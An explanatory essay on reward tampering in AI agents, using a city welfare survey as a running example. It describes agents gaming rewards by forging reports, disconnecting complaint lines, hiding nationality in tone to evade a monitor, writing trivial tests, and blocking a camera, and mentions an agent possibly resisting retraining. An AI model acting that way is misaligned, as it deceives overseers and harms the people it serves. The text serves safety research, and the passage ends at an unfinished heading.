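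Suppose the city's panel judges each year from a log of complaints. If the system provides debt advice, residents' lives rise from 6 to 7, and the panel correctly rates the year at 7 from the complaints that remain. If the system instead disconnects the complaints line, lives stay at 6 and the log is empty. The panel thinks there is a probability p that the line was down and the year was a 6. Otherwise, it assumes that nobody had anything to complain about and the year was an 8. It therefore rates the year at 6p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − 2p, which is higher than the rating for debt advice if p is below 0.5. At p = 0.25 the panel gives 7.5, an overestimate of 1.5, which is larger than the one point of welfare that residents lose by not getting debt advice.

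Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. Compared with the truly best policy, the system increases people's average overestimate of its results, and so looks better. A system can also correct an underestimate in a way that makes the actual results worse, which they call *overjustification*. Suppose quiet work raises lives to 7 but leaves so little trace that the panel rates it at 6. If the advisers spend part of their time writing detailed case notes, lives reach only 6.5, but the panel rates them accurately. The system chooses the case notes because they raise the panel's rating from 6 to 6.5, even though they leave residents worse off.

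Their main theorem is that the system can fail only in these two ways when each state of the world always produces the same observation. If the policy that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best, then the policy that RLHF favors must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem describes an ideal learner with unlimited comparisons, so it does not predict how often trained systems deceive people. The problem would disappear if judges knew the system's exact policy and reasoned perfectly, because they would then know how often an empty log meant a disconnected line.

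Two of their assumptions describe an easier situation than the city's. They assume that the judge has no changing inner state, such as a mood, which excludes any effect a panel evening might have on a resident. They also assume observations depend only on the state of the world and not directly on the agent's actions. They mention, but do not analyze, a system that manages someone's savings and simply assures the owner that the savings are growing. A support system that writes its own annual summary for the panel would be in the same position.

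### Working out what the judges believed

A better reward model could account for what the judges saw and what they concluded from it. If the city knew that the panel had read an empty log as a sign of contentment, it could treat the high rating as approval of contentment instead of disconnected telephones.

Even a system that knows exactly what people believe may not be able to work out what they value. When p = 0.25, the panel's rating of 7.5 gives only a weighted average: 0.25 times the value of a year with the line down plus 0.75 times the value of a year without grievances. The true values, 6 and 8, fit this rating, but so do 9 and 7, and a system that learned those values would disconnect the line on purpose. If the panel sees the same empty log whether the line is down or there are no grievances, more ratings of empty logs cannot show which pair of values is right. Lang and colleagues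 prove in general which differences in value cannot be determined from people's choices.

They also tested the approach on two software examples with simulated judges, using two settings for each. In three of the four cases, the learner that modeled people's beliefs found the best behavior and the standard learner did not. In the fourth, both learners hid the errors, because the feedback did not determine the right values. One of the three successes had the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck. They show that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the model of people's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

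People do not hold beliefs about every detail of what a system has done, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a belief as a list of features and how strongly each seems to be present. For the city's panel, the features might be damp, debt and loneliness. The designers' model can use different features from the panel's, as long as it can represent any values and judgements that the true model allows. Lang and Forré tentatively suggest building such models from large pretrained AI systems, but have not tested this. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) objects that existing belief models need hand-specified beliefs, which do not carry over to open-ended tasks.

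An agent that shares people's goals may still withhold information from them. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study an assistant that shares a person's goals but has to learn what they are. They prove that such an assistant sometimes does best by giving the person less information, even when it could give more with no other downside. It may do so to signal something only it knows, to spare an error-prone person a confusing decision, or to find out what the person wants.

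The last of these motives matters for direct learning. Suppose a panel is choosing between a clinic and a concert hall, and the file shows that the clinic costs almost nothing. Everyone chooses the clinic, so the system learns little about how much they value health. If it withholds the prices, their choice reveals more. A direct-learning agent may therefore keep people less informed to get more informative feedback. Emmons and colleagues show that this motive disappears if people can communicate their preferences to the assistant directly. They call the behavior interference instead of deception, because someone who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate, if less certain, beliefs.

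### The learned rule still reads the survey

Suppose the judges are honest and well informed, the system cannot gain by influencing them, and it correctly learns that they want a plain average of residents' answers. An appendix to the 2019 paper combines a learned rule with partial observations, giving a reward of the form R(O; Θ^R). The judgements determine Θ^R, but the rule still takes the reports O as its input. Each of the three protected agents then values the four projects as follows.

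| Project | Mean welfare | Mean report | Score from the learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Improve lives | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 2. Alter the reporting | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| 3. Rewrite the scoring rule | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4. Win over those who train the rule | 6 | 6 | 6 |

These values are the same as under current-reward-function optimization. Protecting the feedback removes the gain from the path A → D → Θ^R → R but leaves the path A → Θ^O → O → R unchanged.

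Altered reports can also corrupt honest feedback. If the panel judges each year by reading the survey results, forged answers affect both the current score and the panel's view of which policies work. This can happen even if nobody flatters the panel members or chooses them carefully.

The panel could try to teach the rule to give a score of 0 to averages the panel considers implausibly high, such as any above 8. The system can then alter the reports to average exactly 8, which still scores higher than the 7 it would get by improving lives. Lowering the limit to 7 would give forged and honest results the same score, but the system would then lose its reward if it improved residents' lives any further.

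## Agents rewarded on inferred welfare instead of reports

A scoring rule based on survey answers will reward forged answers, even if the city protects the rule itself from tampering. The designers could instead score the system's estimate of how residents are doing, which it already makes from the survey, the complaints log and the damp readings to plan its work. The answers would then serve only as evidence, and the system could discount any evidence it had forged. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed this approach in 2012, eleven years after he first suggested rewarding machines for human happiness.

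### Machines that value smiles

Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, argued that laws like Isaac Asimov's would not make powerful machines safe, because laws are ambiguous and a clever machine could look for loopholes. He wanted to give machines values that would guide what they learn. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build this learned ability permanently into more powerful machines, so that human happiness reinforced those machines' behavior.

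In addition to smiles, Hibbard wanted machines to use predictions of people's future happiness, health and wealth as values. He warned against reducing the values to a single number such as average happiness, which might reinforce behavior that caused the deaths of unhappy people. The city's survey has this flaw, because a miserable resident who dies no longer lowers the average.

In May 2003, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, objected on a mailing list that a drug or vast numbers of tiny manufactured mannequins could satisfy such a machine. He argued that the machine would seem to work until it could replace people with mannequins. Hibbard (2003) began his reply by saying that the essence of intelligence is a simulation model of the world.

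Yudkowsky returned to the objection in a 2006 draft book chapter, asking whether the galaxy would end up covered in "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, answered that this scenario contradicts itself, because it needs a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a tiny picture from a human face. In a mailing-list message that June, Hibbard (2006) added that he had already revised the idea in 2004. In that version, one set of processes keeps learning to recognize people and their happiness, reinforced by the agreement of the people it currently recognizes. Another set learns how to behave, reinforced by the happiness that the first set recognizes. This would let people correct the machine's idea of happiness but also give the machine a reason to influence the people whose agreement trains it.

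In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky later quoted Hibbard's reply and stood by the objection. It applies even to a machine that can tell pictures from faces, because the machine still receives reinforcement for making a picture if the recognizer that supplies its values counts the picture as a smile. Hibbard's reply works only if that recognizer is as discriminating as the machine, even about objects that did not exist when engineers trained the recognizer. Even perfect recognition of smiles would not be enough, because a smile is another kind of report in the city's diagram, and a frightened resident can smile.

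### Scoring the model instead of the observation

Hibbard's 2012 paper, *Model-based Utility Functions*, answers a different challenge. He wrote it in response to Ring and Orseau's delusion box and a related argument by Daniel Dewey, and does not discuss the smiley faces. His agent works in two steps. It uses its history of actions and observations to infer a model of its environment, then computes utility from the states of that model. If h is the history, q the model and z a possible course of hidden events, the utility is

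u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z),

where the sum runs over everything that might have happened out of sight.

Hibbard illustrates the idea with his dogs. He can't see or hear them, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. If he watches a film that evening, he will see many things that aren't true, but his opinion of the dogs will not change.

Designers cannot point to a variable in a model that the agent has yet to learn, so they have to write a specification that the agent later matches to part of its model. If nothing in the learned model fits, the agent fails or keeps looking. One of Hibbard's examples assigns a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. He also mentions wealth and happiness as possible targets, but assumes that suitable matching algorithms exist.

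He supports the proposal with two small examples. In one, an agent earns utility by predicting an on–off variable that it can observe. The variable can change only every fourth step, when it takes a random value. The agent can be sure of three predictions in four and has to guess the other, so it scores 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875 on average. It can also overwrite its observations, but doing so permanently would make it lose track of the variable and lower its average to 0.5, so it leaves them unaltered.

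In Hibbard's examples, the agent earns utility only for predicting or matching variables that it cannot affect, so it protects its observations because it needs the information. He notes that an agent with an accurate model of a fully predictable environment would not need to keep observing for this reason. The city's system, by contrast, is supposed to change residents' lives, and it could save a copy of the true answers before forging the file. It therefore needs a reason not to forge answers that holds even when forging them loses it no information.

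### Why forged answers earn nothing

Everitt and colleagues supply that reason with a causal diagram drawn from the agent's own point of view. Adapted to the city, it looks like this, with A′ standing for next year's plan:

```
   A ───→ W ───→ R
   │      │
   │      ↓
   └→ Θ^O → O ──→ A′
```

The reward now depends on welfare as the system understands it, and no arrow runs from the reports to the reward. The reporting process can affect later rewards only by changing what the system knows when it next plans. The system's only motive for influencing the survey is therefore to make it more informative.

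When the system plans in year k, it first infers from all its evidence how residents' lives are going. It then predicts how each possible plan would change those lives and applies the scoring rule to the predictions. It maximizes

E_k[Σ R(W_t)],

where E_k is an expectation under the beliefs it holds in year k. If it considers recording a 10 for everyone, its model predicts a file full of tens and lives that still average 6, so the plan scores 6. Frightening residents into writing 10 also scores 6, or less if the fear makes their lives worse. Repairing flats scores 7.

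### Tampering with its own beliefs

If the reward depends on the system's beliefs, the system might seem to have a reason to change them. It could erase the damp readings and complaints from its memory and leave only the forged scores of ten, so that next year it would believe everyone was thriving. Everitt and colleagues compare this to the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which offers people the chance to believe their world is perfect.

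The system gains nothing from the erasure because it chooses this year's plan using this year's beliefs. It predicts that after the erasure, lives will average 6 but it will believe they average 10. The rule scores the predicted lives, so the erasure scores 6. The erasure would also lead the system to repair the wrong flats later. But if designers built a system that scored its own predicted future beliefs, the erasure would score 10 and the system would choose it over repairs.

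This argument treats the system as a whole, but many real systems combine a model that predicts outcomes with a planner that searches for actions the model rates highly. The planner can exploit the model's mistakes. Suppose an error in the city's model makes it predict that a resident who receives forty letters in a month will have a perfect life. A planner that searches enough plans will find this one and send every resident forty letters. Everitt and colleagues distinguish this problem from belief tampering because here the model is part of the planner's environment. They think it may be less dangerous than other forms of tampering, since it usually makes the agent ineffective.

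### Reading the belief correctly

In the 2019 version of their paper, Everitt and colleagues claim that agents with belief-based reward have no incentive to tamper with the input to the scoring rule. One practical challenge they mention is interpreting an agent's beliefs. In the 2021 version, they make overcoming this challenge a condition of the result, so belief-based reward solves the problem only if the scoring rule can accurately infer from the agent's beliefs whether the agent has done its task.

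The condition is hard to meet because a machine's belief about residents' lives may be a long list of probabilities or the internal state of a neural network, rather than a sentence. The scoring rule takes this *belief state*, B_t, and returns the reward R(B_t; Θ^R). If the rule interprets some belief states incorrectly and scores them too high, the agent can collect reward by entering one of them.

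After the city's system forges the survey, its belief state represents both that lives average 6 and that the recorded answers average 10. If the designers fitted the rule to earlier years, when answers and lives moved together, they cannot tell which of the two the rule tracks. Suppose the system is also TI-ignoring, so it gains nothing from rewriting the rule or winning over the panel. It then values the four projects as follows.

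| Project | Mean welfare | Mean report | Score if the rule reads believed welfare | Score if the rule reads believed reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Improve lives | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 2. Alter the reporting | 6 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| 3. Rewrite the scoring rule | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4. Win over those who train the rule | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The system improves lives if the rule scores its beliefs about people's welfare, but if the rule scores its beliefs about their reports, it alters the reporting even though it knows that nobody is better off. This is the smiley-face objection again, and making the system more intelligent does not fix the problem, because the mistake is in the rule.

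A partial misreading can also lead to tampering. If the rule gives a weight of λ to believed reports and 1 − λ to believed welfare, altering the reporting scores 6 + 4λ. Improving lives still scores 7, because reports and welfare match in that case. The system therefore tampers when λ is above 0.25.

A rule that reads beliefs correctly may stop doing so after the city retrains the system. Everitt and colleagues describe two predictive models that store 90 percent confidence in the first of two possibilities differently, one as (0.9, 0.1) and the other as (0.1, 0.9). If the system switched formats, an unchanged rule would reward the opposite behavior. A TI-considering agent would foresee this, so it might resist the retraining or make sure the rule changed along with the model. A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to interfere, provided that the model affects the world only through the agent's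 actions, so the city would have to refit the rule after each retraining.

### What a predictive model has reason to store

Even a method that reads an agent's belief state perfectly can't infer welfare from it if the belief state doesn't represent welfare. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent forms its beliefs by learning to predict what it will observe. Keeping track of a hidden fact improves those predictions only if some possible future observation depends on that fact.

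Their grid game meets this condition. The agent sees only four tiles and can cover its view with fake diamonds. At first its view is clear, so it can learn where the real diamonds are. If it tries to add a fifth fake, all the fakes disappear and it sees the real tiles again. A model that keeps track of the real diamonds therefore predicts better than one that treats the fakes as real. Because the agent's beliefs represent the real diamonds, a scoring rule exists that makes it collect them.

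Some distortions of a wellbeing survey also wear off. If the system frightens residents into writing 10 and then stops, their answers will fall as the fear fades, and a model that tracked their actual lives will predict this. Paper questionnaires might likewise expose a forged database.

Other distortions may leave no such trace. Suppose two tenants both answer 8, one because she is content and the other because she has given up expecting anything better. If they will give the same answers, make the same complaints and visit the doctor equally often for the rest of their lives, representing the difference between them would not make a model more accurate, even though their lives differ greatly on some accounts of wellbeing. The city has also never observed a resident's welfare directly, whereas anyone can check what counts as a diamond in the grid game.

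A scoring rule can encourage the agent to look for revealing evidence. Everitt and colleagues point out that it is enough for the rule to give reward only when it is clear that the agent has completed the task. If the city gave credit only for improvements that the system has good evidence of, the system would have a reason to arrange follow-up visits. But this would also favor projects whose benefits are easy to document. If debt advice improves lives by one point but leaves evidence of only half a point, a new playground that improves them by 0.6 points, all of it documented, will score higher.

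### Rewarding the whole history

Another solution is to base the scoring rule on the agent's entire record of actions and observations, which shows whether the agent has followed a particular policy. Everitt and colleagues conclude that if some policy without random choices reliably does the task, there is a *history-based* reward function that encourages the task instead of tampering. This function rewards the agent only as long as it follows that policy. In the grid game, the agent would earn reward only if it took one step up, then moved right, then stopped.

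The city could write such a rule by listing the flats to repair, the residents to visit and the dates of the letters. Forging answers would earn nothing because it would not be on the list. But anyone who could write the list could program the system to follow it. The city uses a reward because it hopes the system will find better plans than its officials can. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and look instead for a rule that rewards success however the agent achieves it. Applying such a rule again requires inferring how residents' lives are going from evidence the system can influence.

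A less ambitious rule could use the action record to withhold reward after known forms of tampering. Edits to the survey database would be easy to detect, but someone would have to decide in advance whether a letter encouraging residents to look on the bright side helps or manipulates them. A history-based rule also cannot deter the agent from replacing it, because the old rule no longer determines the agent's reward once a new one is in force. Designers would have to combine it with a method such as current-reward-function optimization.

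A belief state summarizes the history and cannot contain more information than it, so in principle a history-based rule can reward anything that a belief-based rule can. Beliefs are more convenient because they are shorter and contain everything the agent uses to plan. Everitt and colleagues leave the question of which kind of rule is easier to train to experiments, and suggest that the best rule may use both histories and beliefs.

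### When evidence cannot reveal the truth

A system that knows it forged reports won't be deceived by them, but it may be wrong about the effects of subtler actions. Suppose it sends letters praising how well residents cope, and their survey answers rise to 10. The letters may have improved residents' lives or only changed how they answer. If the system gives probability p to the first explanation and expects lives to average 6 under the second, the expected value of the letters is 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p. It prefers them to repairs worth 7 when p is above 0.25. Further surveys can't show which explanation is right, because both predict more answers of 10.

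Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, show how serious this problem can be. In their model, each state s has a true reward, and a corruption function C_s turns it into the reward that the agent observes:

observed reward(s) = C_s(true reward(s)).

An agent's *regret* is how much less true reward it earns than an agent that knew the truth from the start. The no-free-lunch theorem in "Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" shows that if any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

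The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror world. On the city's scale, a plan truly worth x in one world is worth 10 − x in the other, and the corruption differs so that the system observes the same numbers in both and therefore behaves the same way. Suppose the best plan is worth 7 a year and the worst is worth 3. These values are swapped in the mirror world, so a system that gets 7 in the first world gets 3 in the second, which is 4 less than it could have. If it chooses a plan worth 5, it falls 2 short in each world. No system can guarantee a shortfall smaller than 2, which is half the maximum shortfall of 4.

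A city has good reason to dismiss the mirror world, in which residents give higher answers the worse their lives become. But the theorem means that survey data alone cannot justify trusting the survey, so designers have to assume something about how residents' answers relate to their lives. The theorem does not rule out learning from surveys.

Even under reasonable assumptions, an agent that infers true reward may do badly. A second result in the 2017 paper concerns an agent that maximizes expected true reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence, much as a belief-based agent uses wellbeing reports. The setting is deliberately easy, in that the agent cannot get trapped, it can stay in any state, high true rewards are common, and only a few states are corrupt. But Everitt and colleagues construct cases with just two corrupt states in which this agent does as badly as one that maximizes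 observed reward. If 100 states might be corrupt, its average regret approaches 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent cannot find out which states are corrupt, so it settles in the one that looks best, which in these cases is a bad one.

Researchers had disagreed on the same question about agents that learn what people want by watching them act. Some argued that such agents have no incentive to corrupt their evidence, while others replied that they are as vulnerable as ordinary reinforcement learners. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which an agent always misperceives a person's action in one state and concludes that the person wants to be there. The agent stays in that state permanently, though it never intended to deceive itself. They add that misleading this agent takes a more contrived situation than misleading an ordinary reinforcement learner, so it may be less vulnerable.

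### What independent evidence adds

An ordinary reinforcement learner learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so it has nothing to check a falsely high reading against. In one example from the 2017 paper, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and gives the maximum reading. The robot could discover the fault if it could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower was useful. Everitt and colleagues call this *decoupled* feedback. A later method, decoupled approval, applies a similar separation to people's judgements of an agent's actions.

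They prove that an agent can learn the true rewards if it can assess each state from at least one place known to be free of corruption. Without such a place, it can still learn them if it can assess each state from more than 2q places, at most q of which are corrupt, because the correct readings then outnumber the false ones. For example, three places are enough if at most one is corrupt. Under either condition, the agent that failed in the earlier result eventually earns almost as much per step as one that knew the true rewards from the start.

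The paper's examples of decoupled feedback include stories that convey human values and a supervisor's careful evaluations once the agent is back in the laboratory. The city could use health records, or audits in which outside interviewers visit a random sample of homes. Suppose the system has tried its letters in one district and assigns a probability of 0.5 that they improved lives and 0.5 that they only changed the answers. Sending them everywhere then has an expected value of 8. Suppose also that health records would show an improvement with probability 0.9 if lives had improved and 0.2 if they hadn't. If the records show no improvement, the probability that the letters work falls to 0.11 and their expected value to about 6.4, so the system goes back to repairs. If the records do show an improvement, the expected value rises to about 9.3.

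Seeing these records first is worth a quarter of a point to a belief-based system, because its expected value is 8 if it decides without them and 8.25 if it decides after seeing them. Access is worth nothing to a standard agent, which gets a reward of 10 from the letters whatever the records show.

Additional evidence helps only if its errors are independent of those in the reports. Forging the survey database does not change what a doctor writes, but a tenant who has learned to expect little may tell the survey, the doctor and the interviewer that she is fine. An agent that compares these sources would then find that they agree and could wrongly infer that she is doing well. Everitt and colleagues consider their limit on corruption plausible for faulty sensors, but say that human misjudgements probably need different assumptions. Health records also measure only health, so someone still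 has to decide how much of a good life that covers.

When designers cannot obtain such evidence, the 2017 paper suggests quantilization, which means choosing at random among high-scoring options. This works if good options greatly outnumber corrupt ones. In the paper's easy setting, if at most 0.1 percent of states are corrupt, the average regret is at most about 0.06. The city's options may be less favorable, because there are many ways to write a flattering letter but a limited number of flats to repair.

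### Finding out what the system believes

Audits could also help the city train the rule that reads the system's beliefs. For each audited case, the designers would have the system's belief state and the auditors' verdict on how residents were doing, and they could fit the rule to predict the verdict from the belief state. But a rule that reads what the system expects auditors to conclude would fit these cases as well as one that reads what the system believes about residents' lives.

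The two rules agree whenever the auditors are right, so more audits of the same kind cannot distinguish them. If the system frightens residents into telling the auditors that all is well, the first rule gives a score of 6 and the second gives a 10. Researchers call the problem of getting the first kind of answer *eliciting latent knowledge*, as in the title of *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. The city could make some progress by including cases in which auditors were fooled and somebody later discovered the truth, but the rule would still have to generalize from discovered deceptions to undiscovered ones.

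*Measurement tampering detection* is a narrower task than extracting everything the system has learned about welfare. Suppose the city's survey answers, damp readings and clinic visits all look good. The detector has to determine whether they look good because lives improved or because something interfered with the measurements. The city could train it on measurements from years before the system had access to the data, when the system could not have forged them, and on cases where the measurements contradict one another.

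A detector that performs well on average may still fail once a system optimizes against it. Suppose the scoring rule uses the reports but gives 0 to any plan the detector flags, and the detector misses one tampering plan in a hundred. The detector would look very reliable in a test on randomly chosen plans. But if the system compares 1,000 plans and 200 of them involve tampering, about two will escape detection. If those two score 10 and the best honest plan scores 7, the system will choose one of them.

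## Agents whose objective leaves out the reporting route

A tampering detector protects the reward only if it catches every plan to tamper. Designers can instead change which effects of a plan count toward the system's objective, so that the system gains nothing from altering the reports even if nobody notices. They can exclude effects that pass through the reporting process, exclude later effects, or judge the system on a plan other than the one it carries out.

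### Scoring plans under a default reporting process

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of an environment *delicate* if designers would struggle to write a reward for it and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. One of the paper's examples is a person's political beliefs. The way residents answer a survey also fits, because nobody can say exactly how people should use a scale from 0 to 10, and a system that influences how they use it can easily distort the results.

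A *path-specific objective* counts only the effects of an action that reach the reward without passing through the delicate part. The designers choose a default plan, ā, and predict how the delicate part would develop under it. They then score every other plan, a, as though the delicate part had developed in that way. For the city, this gives

score(a) = r(o(W_a, Θ^O_ā), Θ^R_ā),

where W_a is how residents' lives would go under plan a, and Θ^O_ā and Θ^R_ā are the reporting process and the scoring rule under the default plan.

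Suppose the default plan repeats last year's repairs and leaves the survey and the program alone. Improving lives then scores 7 and altering the reporting scores 6, the same scores they would get if the system judged the future by today's reporting process. Rewriting the rule or winning over the panel also scores 6, because the formula uses the default rule, but both would still score 10 if the designers treated only the reporting process as delicate.

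In the causal diagram, this objective removes the arrow from A to the reporting process, Θ^O. By the path criterion, the system then has no instrumental control incentive on that process. If the system plans several years ahead, the designers also have to remove any arrow from W to Θ^O, because changes in people's lives can affect how they answer later.

The simplest way to set the default is to freeze the delicate part in its present state, as current-reward-function optimization does with the scoring rule. Designers can also use a rule for how the delicate part usually changes, or simulate what would happen under a policy they trust, as counterfactual reward does. Farquhar and colleagues consider the simulation the most principled choice. The simulation could account for residents using the scale differently as they age, for example. Whichever method designers use, the default must not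 depend on the plan the system is choosing, because the incentive would then return.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns a reward of 1 and a short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push that person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. An agent that scores its plans as though the person stayed on the path gains nothing by pushing, so it takes the long path. But if it pushes the person in by accident, it takes the short path.

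The city's system could likewise exploit a distortion it had not aimed for. Suppose a fault deletes the answers of everyone without an internet connection, and the designers use the faulty process as next year's default. The system would then have no reason to repair those residents' flats.

### Benefits and side effects that the objective ignores

A path-specific objective credits therapy only for improving a person's life, not for changing how she answers the survey. In the earlier example, therapy raised a resident's rating from 4 to 8, but only two of those points came from better health and friendships. If the designers place her outlook in Θ^O, therapy scores 6. On an objective-list account, 6 is the right score, but on a life-satisfaction account it leaves out half the benefit. If debt advice would raise her rating to 7 entirely by improving her circumstances, the system would choose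 debt advice even though therapy would leave her more satisfied.

The designers could place her outlook in W instead. The agent would then get full credit for therapy, but also for any letter that persuaded her to be content with less.

Leaving out the reporting route can also make the score fairer. Andreoni and colleagues found that people expected to overstate their happiness by about half a point after a breakup. Suppose a man feels 4 and reports 4.5. A counselor helps him feel 4.5 and be candid, so he again reports 4.5. An ordinary agent would get no credit for the counseling, because the report is unchanged. Under the default process he would still have overstated by half a point and reported 5, so the path-specific objective credits the half-point improvement.

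The agent can still change how people answer as a side effect. The city's system might send cheerful letters because they bring people to the debt advisers, and the letters might also shift how residents use the scale. That shift would not raise the system's score, but it would mislead the officials who read the survey.

Farquhar and colleagues observed a side effect of this kind in a simulated recommendation service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who liked their recommendations visited more often, and all users became more interested in the topics the service showed them. The researchers treated preferences as delicate but let the system try to make users visit more often. Over 100 runs, the path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' preferences but did not stop it, and accuracy did not fall appreciably. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Farquhar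 and colleagues therefore require the delicate part to be *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They say stability is hard to prove.

The objective is also hard to compute. Suppose repairing a tenant's flat makes her happier but, within a year, also makes her harder to please. To score the repair, the designers need to know how she would rate her life in the repaired flat if she still had the standards of someone living with damp. No experiment can put her in that position. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments cannot identify path-specific effects that extend beyond one time step, although designers can compute them in a simulator or estimate them under further assumptions. A simulator of the city would need the function o, which describes how each resident's life determines the number they report, and nobody has that function.

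### When lives improve later than reports

Designers can also restrict how far ahead the system looks. This has an obvious drawback, because helping people often takes longer than altering what they report. Suppose repairs leave this year's answers at 6 and raise them to 7 from next year on. Forging the answers gives an average of 10 this year, after which the city corrects the file. Over H years, the totals are

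repairs: 6 + 7(H − 1)
forging: 10 + 6(H − 1).

Repairs have the higher total only if H is greater than 5. An agent that counts only the current year compares 6 with 10 and forges the answers.

A longer horizon lets the system count the later rewards from repairing flats, but also those from more elaborate tampering that takes time to prepare. It might spend this year obtaining permission to edit the survey file, while the answers stay at 6, and then record a 10 in every later year. Over six years, the total reward is 56, compared with 41 for repairs.

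*MONA*, whose title stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes a way to keep the first kind of patience without the second. The agent maximizes only its reward for the current step, but an overseer adds an estimate of how useful the action will be later. An ordinary agent choosing action a_i in state s_i maximizes

r(s_i, a_i) + expected later rewards,

whereas the agent in *MONA* maximizes

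r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i),

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's approval. The approval must not depend on what happens after the agent acts.

Suppose the city's overseer expects repairs to bring one extra point in each of the next five years and expects no later benefit from the other plans.

| Plan | Six-year total for an ordinary agent | This year's score | Approval | Score plus approval |
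|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair flats | 41 | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Forge this year's answers | 40 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Prepare to forge later answers | 56 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Rewrite next year's scoring rule, or win over the panel that trains it | 56 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The ordinary agent prepares to tamper, while the agent with a short horizon repairs flats. This result depends on the size of the approval. If the overseer counted only three years of benefits, repairs would be worth 9 and the system would forge this year's answers. The city could avoid this by leaving the survey out of the reward and using approval alone, but the system's behavior would then depend entirely on the overseer's judgement.

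Theorem 3.1 of *MONA* concerns the incentives in these two designs. When it chooses a_i, an agent trained by this method has an instrumental control incentive on s_i, r_i^I and r_i^A, but not on any later state or reward. An ordinary agent also has one on all the later states and rewards. (In the diagram used for the proof, a_i can affect s_i.)

The proof uses the path criterion. For an ordinary agent, a_i affects s_i, which affects s_(i+1), and so on, and each state affects a reward that the agent maximizes. The new method keeps the arrows between states, but later rewards are no longer utility nodes for a_i, so a path through a later state never reaches anything that the agent maximizes when it chooses a_i.

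Under the theorem, the agent still has an incentive to influence its current approval, for example by making a rater think that a bad plan will turn out well. The theorem also does not rule out tampering in several steps. The overseer might let the system edit the survey file to fix typing errors. The next year, the system could forge the answers in one step, and would do so if its approval for repairs had fallen below four points.

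A short-sighted agent can perform well if its overseer's approval reflects later reward. *MONA* includes a proof that if the approval equals the reward an expert would go on to collect, the agent earns at least as much as the expert. If it equals the reward the best possible policy would collect, the agent behaves optimally. But "optimal" here refers to the reward the designers measure, so an overseer whose approval perfectly predicted future survey scores, including forged ones, would approve of the agent getting access to the file.

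The overseer's understanding also limits what the system can learn. If evening choirs helped people out of debt but the overseer could not see why, the system would receive no approval for starting one. Because of this limitation, the 2025 paper did not recommend the method for the systems of its time.

### Experiments with foresighted approval

The Google DeepMind researchers compared ordinary reinforcement learning with the new method in three settings. In one, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, then programs that passed them without solving the problem. It earned high rewards but did badly on hidden tests. With the new method's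 short horizon, it earned lower rewards but did better on the hidden tests. The researchers did ten training runs with each method.

A wellbeing system that drafted next year's questionnaire would be in a similar position. It could choose sensible questions that residents could easily answer favorably, and so score highly without doing much for them.

In the second setting, the model reviewed invented loan applications. It had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the rewritten text alone. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality.

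Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more favorably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. The monitor almost never flagged this. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the model's score dropped sharply. The model trained with the short horizon scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its score. The monitor seems to have contributed little to these results, because they were similar when the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality.

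The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a grid game in which the agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera with one box can push in both and earn two rewards. Agents with long horizons blocked the camera, but the agent that looked only one step ahead did not. With inaccurate approval, agents needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but there was still a horizon long enough for the task and too short for the agent to learn to block the camera.

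The protection failed when approval depended on outcomes. In the loan setting, the researchers replaced the overseer's forecast with a test run, in which a separate, frozen model made the decision from the rewritten application. The trained model's approval depended on how that decision turned out. It soon learned to write in a tone that led the frozen model to use nationality. The two models needed no shared plan for this to happen, because the trained model was rewarded for anything that moved the frozen model toward decisions that turned out well.

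*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces the grid experiment but replaces the perfect approval with approval from a model trained on data. In small pilot runs with the best learned overseer, no reward hacking was observed, but the agent showed the intended behavior only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent under perfect approval. The agent usually neither tampered nor did the task. A city that trained an approval model on a few years of data might likewise end up with a system that forged no answers but repaired little.

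### Asking about a plan that the system did not carry out

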